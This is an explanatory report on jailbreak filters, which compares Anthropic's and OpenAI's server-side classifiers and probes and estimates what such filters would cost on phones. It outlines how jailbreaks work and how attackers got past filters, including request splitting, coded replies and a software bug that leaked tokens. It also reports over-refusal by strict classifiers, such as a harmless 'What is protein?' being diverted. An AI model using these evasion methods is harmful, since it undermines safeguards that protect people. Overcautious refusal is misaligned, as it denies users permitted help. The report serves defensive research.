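# Server-side jailbreak defences and whether they can run on phones

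## Jailbreaks, the filters that catch them, and the argument about phones

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Most people use these models through a hosted service, where the model runs in a company's data centre and the user's phone or computer only sends the message and displays the answer. Companies train the models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions to build a weapon. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give an answer that its safety training or its operator's rules forbid. Since training does not stop every jailbreak, companies also add filters and monitor traffic for misuse. Smaller models now run directly on phones, without a data centre, and a common argument is that companies cannot use the same filters and monitoring there.

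### Why training a model to refuse is not enough

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, describes a jailbreak as a transformation. The attacker rewrites a request that the model would refuse and sends the new version. The attack succeeds if the answer fulfils the original request. Some attackers present the request as part of a role-play. Others encode it in a cipher, translate it into a language such as Zulu, or have a program search for a string of characters that gets the model to comply. The Crescendo attack spreads the request over several turns, starting with harmless ones.

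Developers teach refusal mainly by fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model towards answers that people rate highly. *GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of this training that earlier research had identified. The first is conflicting objectives. The model has learned both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, so an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing means disobeying an ordinary instruction. The second is mismatched generalization. The model learns ciphers and rare languages from its general training data, but the much smaller set of safety examples hardly covers them, so it can understand requests that it has not reliably learned to refuse. Xu and colleagues also observe that attacking is easier than defending, because a defender has to close every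 path and an attacker needs only one that works.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer. Mia and colleagues measured it for nine attacks on seven models of about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and three models of 13 to 14 billion. Averaged over the attacks, the rate ranged from 44% to 74% on the smaller models and from 33% to 64% on the larger ones. It varied widely between attacks. AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to produce readable prompts, succeeded at least 98% of the time on all seven small models, whereas GCG, which searches for gibberish suffixes, succeeded 1% of the time or less on six of them. Size did not always help, as the larger version of the model Vicuna gave harmful answers more often than the smaller one. All ten models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the figures are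 a poor guide to newer models.

### Where a defence can sit

Xu and colleagues sort defences by the stage at which they act. The stage also largely determines who pays for the computing, and when.

| Stage | What the defence does | When it costs computing |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filter | Checks the prompt before the model answers | At every prompt; some methods need several passes |
| System prompt | Adds safety instructions to the standing text that steers the model | At every message, for the extra tokens |
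| Fine-tuning | Retrains the model to refuse | Mostly once, in training |
| Intra-process | Reads or alters the model's computation while it runs | During every answer, usually in a single pass |
| Post-filter | Checks, blocks or rewrites the reply | At every reply; some methods need several passes |

An input classifier works as a pre-filter, checking the user's prompt before it reaches the protected model, the one that answers the user. An output classifier checks the reply, either while the model is writing it or afterwards. An exchange classifier checks the reply together with its prompt, which helps when a reply such as "heat the mixture slowly" is harmless after one question and dangerous after another. Any of these can be a guard model, a separate model used only to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is the best-known family of guard models.

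Intra-process filters avoid the second model. A linear probe, for example, is a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Mia and colleagues built a similar system that runs the prompt through the model once and passes the last token's activations from one chosen layer to a small classifier. If the classifier flags the prompt, the system refuses; otherwise, the model continues from the computation it has already done. However, *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out that a probe is tied to the one model whose activations it reads and cannot screen a prompt before that model starts processing it.

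Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, an earlier survey of filters alone, that an attack on a filtered model must both get past the filter and make the model produce the harmful answer. They judge a filter by its false positive rate, latency and extra memory as well as by how many attacks it stops. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter wrongly flags. At a rate of 1%, someone who sends an assistant fifty harmless requests a day would be wrongly refused about every other day. Latency is the delay that the filter adds before the user sees a result. Wang and colleagues calculate it by subtracting the model's response time without the filter from its response time with it, and they measure extra memory the same way.

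Engineers can reduce the computation that filtering requires in several ways. In a cascade, a filter that uses little computation checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more. Distillation trains a small model to reproduce the judgements of a larger one.

### One message through a hosted service

Microsoft documents how a message travels through Foundry, its cloud service for businesses that build applications with models from OpenAI and other developers. Suppose a user of one of these applications asks how to poison someone. The application sends the prompt to a Microsoft data centre, normally in the region the business has chosen.

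Microsoft's classifiers rate the severity of each prompt for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Others look for jailbreaks, which Microsoft lists as "user prompt attacks", and for indirect attacks, in which the hostile instructions sit inside a document or web page that the model reads. Business customers choose the severity at which a control reacts and whether it blocks the message or only attaches a warning for the application to handle. They need Microsoft's approval to turn the content controls off altogether.

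If the prompt passes, the protected model generates a reply on the service's own hardware. The model itself stores none of the exchange. If it works as an agent, meaning it can call outside tools, the service can also check what the agent proposes to send to a tool and what the tool returns.

Microsoft filters the prompt, then runs the reply through the classifiers too. This happens during the request, so the user waits for it.

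Providers can also log and review use to look for misuse across many conversations or accounts, often after the fact, rather than block a single message. Microsoft uses the classifiers' results to score each customer's pattern of use: how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts raise the score. The service may then sample flagged prompts and replies for a second review, by default with an AI model, and an employee may step in when the automated review's confidence is too low. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, usually allows it to explain or fix the problem, and can suspend or end its access. The customer is a business, so it may lose access because of prompts someone else typed.

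Customers with highly confidential data can apply to turn off the storage and human review, but Microsoft warns that this may make detection less accurate, so there is already a trade-off between privacy and monitoring in the data centre.

Other providers' filters, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, run at the same points on the path. Each check runs on machines that the provider controls, so the user cannot skip the filter, inspect its weights or delete the log.

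### Why models move to phones

On a phone, the owner controls the hardware that runs the model. Phones run small language models, with up to a few billion parameters, and even these need shrinking. Quantization saves memory and time by storing each of a model's weights in fewer bits. A model with 3 billion parameters takes up about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

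Developers most often give privacy as the reason for running language models on phones. A phone assistant may handle chat history and the contents of the screen, as *FlexServe* (2026) notes, and a local model can do so without sending that data off the phone. A local model also works without a signal. It can reduce data-centre costs too, because the phone's owner has already paid for the processor. *lm-Meter* (2025) cites an estimate that serving the whole world's population with a model like GPT-4, at 50 tokens per second, would take roughly 100 million Nvidia H100 processors. Apple and Google both ship phones with language models built in.

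Moving a model to a phone does not make it harder to jailbreak. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts still worked on four small models running on a OnePlus phone. Quantization may make the problem worse. Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) found in *LiteLMGuard* that quantized versions of Phi-2 and RedPajama, running on the device, answered harmful requests without any jailbreak.

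### The argument

A clear statement of the case against server-style filters on phones comes from Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*. They work at Qualcomm, which designs phone processors, and they call the pairing of a language model with a guard model "prohibitively expensive for on-device deployment". Their reasoning comes to this:

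1. Safety training leaves gaps, so a model needs further layers of defence around it.
2. The standard layer is a guard model, a second language model that reads the prompt together with the finished reply.
3. A second language model adds heavily to the memory and computing that the system needs, and the user sees nothing until the guard has read the whole reply.
4. Phones have little memory or computing power to spare.
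5. Therefore the standard layer is unsuitable for a phone.

They quantified the third premise. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters needed 2.1 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. Adding a 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard raised this to 4.6 billion and doubled the memory requirement. A larger guard model rated 71% of replies to a set of harmful prompts as safe without the added guard, and 99% with it.

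The doubling is a ratio, though, and a ratio alone does not show whether a given phone can handle the load. Alfarra and colleagues object to the second model, and they use the argument to motivate a different way of protecting phones. They distil the combined behaviour of the model and its guard into about a hundred learned vectors, which the phone places in front of each prompt.

Others object to the loss of the server itself. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, notes that on a user's device a provider cannot limit the rate of queries or control what other software is running, and that malware, for example, can easily switch off or alter the provider's logs. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, add that local deployment moves the duty of care from a central provider to whoever builds the application, who may have none of the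 controls of a managed service.

### Three claims inside it

Put together, these objections contain three claims. They are logically separate, so evidence for one can leave the others untouched.

**The filter does not fit on the device.** This is a claim about memory, time and energy. Relevant evidence includes counts of operations and bytes, timings on real phones, and what manufacturers already ship. The figures from Alfarra and colleagues are also relevant, but they only cover a guard model about as big as the model it guards. They don't cover a probe or an input classifier a hundredth the size.

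**A filter small enough to fit is too weak.** Testing this claim means measuring how much protection is lost as the filter shrinks, which speed tests can't show. This requires running attacks against both small and large filters and reporting the false positive rate along with the attack success rate, because a filter that blocks nearly everything will also block nearly every jailbreak. The results also depend on whether the attackers knew about the filter and adapted to it. Large guard models are an imperfect standard for comparison, since Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can fool guard models with specially optimized text.

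**A filter cut off from a server cannot be updated, watched or enforced.** Even a fast, accurate filter is useless once someone deletes it, so the relevant evidence is security analysis of who controls the device, what that person can change, and which of the server's functions need data from many users. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and finds commercial technology in production for fifteen of them. However, Ansari based the ratings on large commercial providers, and he assumes, without measuring it, that mechanisms that depend on a platform are less effective on consumer hardware.

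A phone's owner has good reason to remove the filter if they want forbidden answers, but not if the filter protects their assistant from a malicious email it has just opened. Phones that run their own models can also still depend on a server to some degree. In *Nexus* (2026), a system for running models on phones and computers, the device generates every answer, but a server chooses, prepares and delivers the model, then collects measurements from the device.

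## What production filters on servers achieve and cost

Arguments that a filter will not fit on a phone usually start from how much compute filters use on servers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures, for filters it calls Constitutional Classifiers. The version it described in January 2025 added nearly a quarter to the compute needed to run the model, and the version it described a year later adds about 1%.

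### The first version: filters trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods of prompting that get detailed forbidden answers to nearly every question in a domain. They were concerned about people without scientific training who want to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and need help with many steps in a row. They assume, for simplicity, that such a person completes a step 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with a partial one. On those assumptions, the person has about a 36% chance of completing twenty steps with an unguarded model. If a filter reduces four answers in ten to partial ones, the chance falls to about 0.5%. A filter that misses many answers can therefore still be very useful against weapons projects. The same reasoning doesn't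 apply to harms that need only one answer, such as a method of suicide.

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the filter should block and what it should let through. For chemical weapons, the blocked side includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted side includes common medicines, household products and school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues turned the list into a filter in three steps:

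1. A version of Claude without refusal training wrote questions across all the categories, then harmful and harmless replies to them.
2. Other software multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. A language model also invented new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
3. The researchers fine-tuned language models to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones, adding a stock of ordinary harmless text to keep false alarms down.

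To cover a new threat, engineers edit the list and generate the data again.

The first version used an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier was also trained to block attempts to agree on a code with the model. After each token the model wrote, the output classifier estimated whether the complete reply would be harmful, and the system stopped the reply if the estimate passed a threshold. Users could start reading immediately, but the classifier sometimes stopped a reply too late. Of 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, 117 already contained harmful information when the classifier stopped them.

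Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a single method of getting answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and they sent in 113 reports. A reply counted as a success if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's reply. No report achieved that on all ten questions, although Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary from 2026, mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty on the first generation. The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product.

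People usually quote figures from a later, more practical version. Its classifiers were based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is smaller than the model they protected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, the attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, and the system refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 production conversations. With rules covering the wider set of weapons, the same method refused about 1.74%. No human attackers had tested this version, so its 4.4% is weaker evidence than the prototype's 3,000 hours of human testing.

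Sharma and colleagues estimated the added cost, 23.7%, from Anthropic's model prices rather than by measuring computation directly. An average exchange in their sample had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so most of the extra cost came from having a second model read long inputs. Much smaller classifiers would have cost less, but when the researchers trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones consistently caught more attacks at the same false positive rate.

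### Judging the reply together with the question

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first identified two general weaknesses in the older design. An attacker could break a request into harmless-looking pieces, which the input classifier failed to put together. An attacker could also have the model disguise its reply so that it looked harmless to an output classifier that never saw the question.

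These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were not very reassured by this, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that reduces accuracy less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt alone. As the model writes, the classifier then checks the reply in batches of tokens, together with the whole conversation so far. A coded reply is easier to recognize next to the message that set up the code, and a request split into pieces often becomes recognizable once the model starts combining them. The system stores its computations on earlier text so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every batch.

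The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced, because a model the size of Haiku now read the replies instead of a smaller one. But attackers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per query.

### Sending only suspicious cases to the larger filter

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first passed about 10% of traffic to the second, which was fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and was about three times as large. The first classifier could tolerate many false alarms because flagging an exchange only triggered the second check.

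The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from a newer second-stage classifier and better engineering around it, which together used three times less compute than the old classifier even without a first stage. Adding the first stage reduced compute by a little less than another factor of two. The small first-stage classifier still had to read everything, and it accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute.

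### A probe inside the protected model

The next step was to replace the small classifier with something that barely needed any computation. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on Claude's activations, which the system normally discards after use. For each token, the probe computes a score

z = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations from all the layers, and w and b are numbers learned in training. A standard function then converts z into a probability of harm. The operation is so small next to running a second language model that its cost is practically zero.

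A plain probe of this kind did not work well enough, partly because single tokens can set it off. A word that often appears in dangerous text may score high even in a harmless sentence, and a single false alarm during a live reply interrupts the user. The researchers therefore averaged the scores over a window of 16 tokens during training, so that the probe had to detect harm over a stretch of text. In use, they replaced the window with a running average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

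The other difficulty is that each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a judgement at every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would label the paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so the probe would learn to give it a 50% probability of being harmful.

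Cunningham and colleagues solved this by weighting each token's error in proportion to exp(z), where z is now the averaged score, so high-scoring tokens dominate the training. A token with a score of 3 counts about 148 times as much as one with a score of −2. The probe is therefore penalised very little for rating a harmless opening as harmless, even if the conversation later turns dangerous, but heavily for confidently flagging a conversation that stays harmless.

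The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges containing jailbreak attempts. They set every filter to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, which was better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as good as the one built on Haiku 4.5. It did best when it read every layer. It also flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

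The probe and the external classifiers tended to make different mistakes. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's stopped more attacks than either alone, and more than a pair of external classifiers. The researchers chose the best weights on the same data they tested on, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

### The combined system and its results

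The final system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If the score stays below a threshold, nothing else happens. If it rises above the threshold, the classifier built on Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The reply stops if the final score is too high. The probe accounts for slightly more than half the weight in that score, even after the larger model has run.

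Anthropic ran this system on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, a trial in which a new system runs alongside the one in service. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

Human attackers tested all four designs through a bug bounty, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They had to find one method that would get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each question, a language model wrote a marking scheme based on answers from an unguarded model, and a reply counted if it scored at least half as well as those answers. Cunningham and colleagues called a method a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five questions, and "universal" only if it succeeded on all eight.

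| System | Filter computing (older system = 100) | Rough addition to the cost of running the model | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 24% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 36% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 7% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

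The computing figures from Cunningham and colleagues are relative to the older filter, so 3.5 means 3.5% of that filter's computing, not of Claude's. Multiplying them by 23.7%, the overhead Sharma and colleagues estimated for the first generation, gives the computing each filter adds to Claude's, shown in the next column. These results are approximate because the two papers' baseline systems differed and the protected models changed. The result for the final system is close to Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%, which assumes the filter handles the traffic of Claude Opus 4.

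The final eightfold drop in compute comes almost entirely from the design. If running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on every exchange takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade took about 0.43 units, with a third of a unit for running the small classifier on everything and a tenth for running the larger one on 10% of traffic. With a probe in front that takes almost no compute, nearly all the compute goes to the 5.5% of traffic that reaches the larger classifier, which takes 0.055 units.

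The evidence on robustness is more limited, because the four rates rest on 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries. The final system faced about 198,000 queries over an estimated 1,736 hours. At the oldest system's rate, attackers would have found three or four vulnerabilities on average with that many queries, and would have found one or none by chance about one time in nine. In the later rounds, attackers also received sample questions with marking schemes, which should have made their work easier and makes the low count more impressive. Four of the eight questions also changed between rounds.

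No one in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the cascade or the final system. Expert attackers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty with no winner therefore shows only that the participants found the system hard to break.

Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of 2025. The drop is about a third when compared with Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older design, which refused 0.073%. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. All of these rates are low enough that few users would notice. At 0.05%, someone sending fifty harmless messages a day would be wrongly refused about once every forty days.

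The narrow subject probably helps keep false positives low. Few ordinary messages discuss anything like nerve agents, so a filter can be strict about them without affecting many people. Cunningham and colleagues did not test whether the same design could block harassment, sexual content or advice on self-harm at a similar false positive rate, and a phone assistant may need filters for all of those.

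### How much of the saving depends on the data centre

These results suggest that a strong filter does not have to use nearly as many computing resources as the model it protects. Alfarra and colleagues estimated the resources a phone would need for a guard model that was as large as the protected model and had to check everything. Anthropic's filter checks everything with a probe and rarely needs the second model.

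On a phone, the cascade would save processing time and battery but not space, because the phone would still have to store the whole second model, the Haiku 4.5 classifier, and load it into memory for the occasional suspicious message. In a data centre, one copy can serve many users, so running it on 5.5% of exchanges takes about 5.5% of the resources needed to run it on all of them. Haiku is small by Anthropic's standards, but it is still a general-purpose language model that the company sells as a hosted service.

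The probe does not have this size problem, but it reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model than any that runs on a phone. Its accuracy may depend on how well the protected model represents what a conversation is about, which needs to be tested on small models. The attackers in Anthropic's tests also worked only through an interface to the guarded model, whereas a phone's owner might have direct access to the probe or the classifier.

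### OpenAI's two-tier filter

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar structure with a different first step. A fast classifier detects whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a second model reasons about the content to determine whether it falls into a forbidden category, such as help with turning a pathogen into a weapon. The system checks the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the final reply, for all traffic to the reasoning version of GPT-5 and its smaller "mini" version.

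Sorting by topic is easier than what Anthropic's first stage tries to do, which is recognize jailbreaks. But the compute-intensive second tier then has to examine every biology question, including students' homework. The compute saved depends on how small a share of the traffic concerns biology, and it would shrink with each new subject the filter had to cover.

OpenAI published each tier's recall, the share of relevant cases it catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. The topic classifier had a recall of 96% and a precision of 74%, so about a quarter of the conversations it passed on were not about biology. The second tier had a recall of 84% and a precision of 65%. To make this second test hard, OpenAI filled it with borderline cases and jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, so the figures are a poor guide to performance on ordinary traffic. OpenAI also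 tuned both tiers to maximise recall, accepting more false alarms.

Outside testers gave a better idea of how the layers work together. Nineteen people with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours attacking GPT-5 and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three contained specific information of practical use for a weapon, and that its second tier would have blocked all three. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found one jailbreak that evaded every layer. Its testers had seen details of the monitor's design that ordinary attackers would lack, and OpenAI was fixing the flaw when it published the card.

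OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's approach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes filters that read the model's activations. The company first used them with GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In higher-risk uses, a suspicious pattern pauses the reply on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it is not, the reply resumes. Activation filters also help with the first-tier sorting by topic, which now covers cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. OpenAI trains and tunes the filters separately for each model, so each new release needs new ones.

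The second tier is still a large model. OpenAI compares it to gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether a text breaks it. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters and says the model can need a lot of time and computing power. Even the smaller version is several times larger than the language models that phones run. The report also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, which is encouraging for building a small filter with one narrow job.

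### Wider filters and more false alarms in 2026

The low refusal rates in Anthropic's January 2026 results did not last once the company had a more dangerous model to protect. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which it offered only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models lists new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and for work on building frontier language models. When a classifier is triggered, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the user instead. A false alarm is less annoying when it leads to a weaker answer rather than a refusal, so Anthropic can set the filters more strictly.

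Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers very strictly. In *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was switched to a weaker model, though the same question soon got a normal answer. Anthropic reported that the later Fable 5.1 had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but said the classifiers would still block some harmless requests out of caution. It had found no critical-severity jailbreak.

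OpenAI's figures show the same trade-off. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 83% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66% for the main GPT-5.6 model, but the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95%. These results include refusals by the model itself, so they don't isolate the filter's effect. They still suggest that wrongful refusals remain a problem in sensitive subjects, even where computing demands no longer are.

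Some server-side checks still take a lot of compute. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, to catch it exceeding its instructions. OpenAI says this has a "significant compute cost". The monitoring targets misbehaviour by the model rather than jailbreaks, but an assistant that can send email or move files on a phone might need something like it.

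### Filters that were not running

Software errors can undermine a filter even when it runs on a company's own servers. During the 2025 tests, Anthropic received a report of an apparent universal jailbreak that actually exploited a software error, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that such errors can be as effective as a jailbreak, however good the classifier is.

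A much larger gap came to light in 2026. Anthropic first released models with classifiers to block biological weapons content in May 2025. But until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on the platforms contractors used to give feedback on the models, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

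## Calculating what a filter costs on a phone

Anthropic's figure of about 1% is for a filter in a data centre. A few short formulas give a first estimate of the memory and computation a filter would need on a phone. The estimate depends mostly on the filter's size.

### The formulas

The memory that a model's weights take up, in bytes, is

memory = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

*FlexServe* lists the size of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, as 7.5 GB at 8 bits per weight. The formula gives 8 billion bytes, which is about 7.5 GB if a gigabyte is counted as 1.07 billion bytes, as it often is in software.

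A model also needs working memory to store intermediate results for every token, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Suppose a model has 28 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at 16 bits each. It would need about 57 megabytes for a conversation of 500 tokens, and more than a gigabyte for a document of 10,000 tokens.

To read or write one token, a model with N parameters needs roughly

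operations = 2N

because it multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. The 2.1 billion operations per token that Alfarra and colleagues reported for a 1-billion-parameter model fit this rule. The rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. For a 3-billion-parameter model this adds at most about 3% over 500 tokens, but by the 10,000th token it adds more than half. The rule also overstates the work of very small filters. Many of their parameters may belong to a table where the filter looks up each word, which takes almost no arithmetic.

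A linear probe needs far less. If it reads L layers, each of which produces d numbers per token, it needs about

operations = 2Ld

Cunningham and colleagues' probe read every layer of the model. For a 3-billion-parameter model, which could plausibly have 28 layers of width 3,072, such a probe would need about 172,000 operations per token, compared with 6 billion for the model itself.

### One question, four filters

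Suppose a phone runs a model with 3 billion parameters, and the user sends a 300-token prompt and gets a 200-token reply. The model processes 500 tokens at 6 billion operations each, for a total of 3 trillion operations. A guard model processes the prompt before the model answers, then processes the prompt and reply together, for a total of 800 tokens. A small input classifier processes only the prompt, and a probe monitors the whole exchange.

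| Component | Tokens read or written | Operations (trillions) | Compared with the phone's model | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone's model, 3 billion parameters | 500 | 3.0 | 100% | 6 GB | 1.5 GB |
| Guard model, 8 billion | 800 | 12.8 | 427% | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Guard model, 1.1 billion | 800 | 1.8 | 59% | 2.2 GB | 0.55 GB |
| Input classifier, 15 million | 300 | 0.009 | 0.3% | 30 MB | 7.5 MB |
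| Linear probe | 500 | 0.00009 | 0.003% | 0.17 MB | 0.04 MB |

The largest guard needs about 1,400 times as many operations as the input classifier, so a claim about how much computation filters need should specify the kind of filter. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* claims that limited resources make it hard for small models on phones to use powerful content filters or have several models check each other's output. The table supports this for the 8-billion-parameter guard. But the paper also lists Llama Guard 3-1B, which is about the size of the smaller guard, as a lightweight defence.

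Engineers can somewhat reduce the guards' share of the computation. If a guard stores and reuses its computation for the prompt, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, it processes 500 tokens instead of 800, which takes 8 trillion operations for the larger guard and 1.1 trillion for the smaller. But many guard models also process a list of forbidden categories each time. Processing a 200-token list twice would add 400 tokens to the original 800, unless the phone stores the computation for the list too.

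Long inputs take much more computation to check. If the user asks for a 200-token summary of a 6,000-token document, the smaller guard needs about 27 trillion operations to check the document and then the whole exchange, nine times as many as the phone's model needed to answer the short question. Attackers also hide indirect attacks in documents and web pages, so skipping these inputs to save computation would leave a large gap in the defence.

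### How much memory phones have in 2026

Phone makers have less memory to spare than they expected. According to *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026), by the memory-market research firm TrendForce, 12 GB is becoming standard in high-end phones while 16 GB gets rarer. Mid-range phones are going back to 8 GB, and most entry-level phones have around 4 GB. TrendForce still expects the average to rise to 8.5 GB this year, partly because makers are dropping models with 2 or 3 GB. TMTPost's *Global Average Smartphone Memory Hits 8.4GB by December 2025* (2026) reports another firm's estimate that the average was already 8.4 GB in December 2025, and about 11 GB in phones costing over $600.

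The cause is the price of memory. Rao (2026), in *Thanks, AI companies*, reports an estimate that memory made up 59% of component costs in phones under $400 in early 2026. Rao attributes the memory shortage largely to AI companies buying memory for their data centres. In February, the research firm IDC (2026) predicted that a phone that once came with 12 GB might now come with 8 GB at the same price. By August, IDC (2026) reported that the cost of memory and storage chips had risen more than 300% in a year.

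At 4 bits per weight, the 8-billion-parameter guard would take up a third of the memory in a typical new high-end phone, half in a mid-range phone, and all 4 GB in an entry-level phone. The smaller guard would take up about 5%, 7% and 14%, respectively. The input classifier would take up only 0.2% of the entry-level phone's memory. The model that the filter protects would take up more than a third of that memory, so an entry-level phone may not be able to run the model at all.

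The operating system and apps also use memory. *FlexServe* reports that a OnePlus 12 with 16 GB had 8.83 GB in use immediately after starting up. That leaves about 7.2 GB, enough for the 3-billion-parameter model and the larger guard at 4 bits, which together take 5.5 GB before any working memory. A 12 GB phone with the same software would have only about 3.2 GB free, enough for the model and the smaller guard. Android fills spare memory with data from recent apps and can clear some of it to make room, but those apps would then take longer to reopen.

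### One user per processor

A processor has to fetch a model's weights from memory before it can use them. When the model generates text, fetching usually takes longer than the arithmetic, because the processor has to fetch all the weights again for every new token.

A data centre needs fewer weight fetches per user because it processes many conversations together. If a hundred users are waiting for their next token, the server fetches each weight once and uses it for all of them. A phone fetches the weights for only one user. It also has to make room for a guard that may go unused for most of the day.

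The phone's one advantage is that the guard processes far more tokens than it generates. All 300 tokens of a prompt are available from the start, so the guard can fetch each weight once and apply it to all of them. Its verdict is only a token or two long, while the protected model has to generate 200 tokens one after another.

At 4 bits, the 3-billion-parameter model takes up 1.5 GB, which the phone must read for each of the 200 tokens. If the phone's memory delivers 50 GB per second, reading the full 300 GB takes six seconds. The larger guard takes up 4 GB and is read twice, once for each check, which takes 0.16 seconds. The guard does over four times as much arithmetic as the model but moves less than 3% as much data as the model does while writing, so operation counts alone exaggerate a guard's share of the time.

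A guard that checks the reply as the model writes it loses much of this advantage. Checking after every token would mean fetching 4 GB 200 times, which would take 16 seconds. Checking every 20 tokens would take 0.8 seconds, but the user could read up to 20 tokens before the guard checked them.

### From operations to seconds

Dividing the number of operations by a chip's advertised speed underestimates the running time. *FlexServe* gives an example from a development board, not a phone. The board's neural processing unit (NPU), a processor designed for AI models, has an advertised speed of 6 trillion operations per second. It took 1.94 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with Llama 3.1 8B. By the 2N rule, that prompt requires about 2 trillion operations, so the NPU ran at a little over 1 trillion per second, around 18% of its advertised speed. The board's ordinary processor took 30 seconds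 to process the same prompt.

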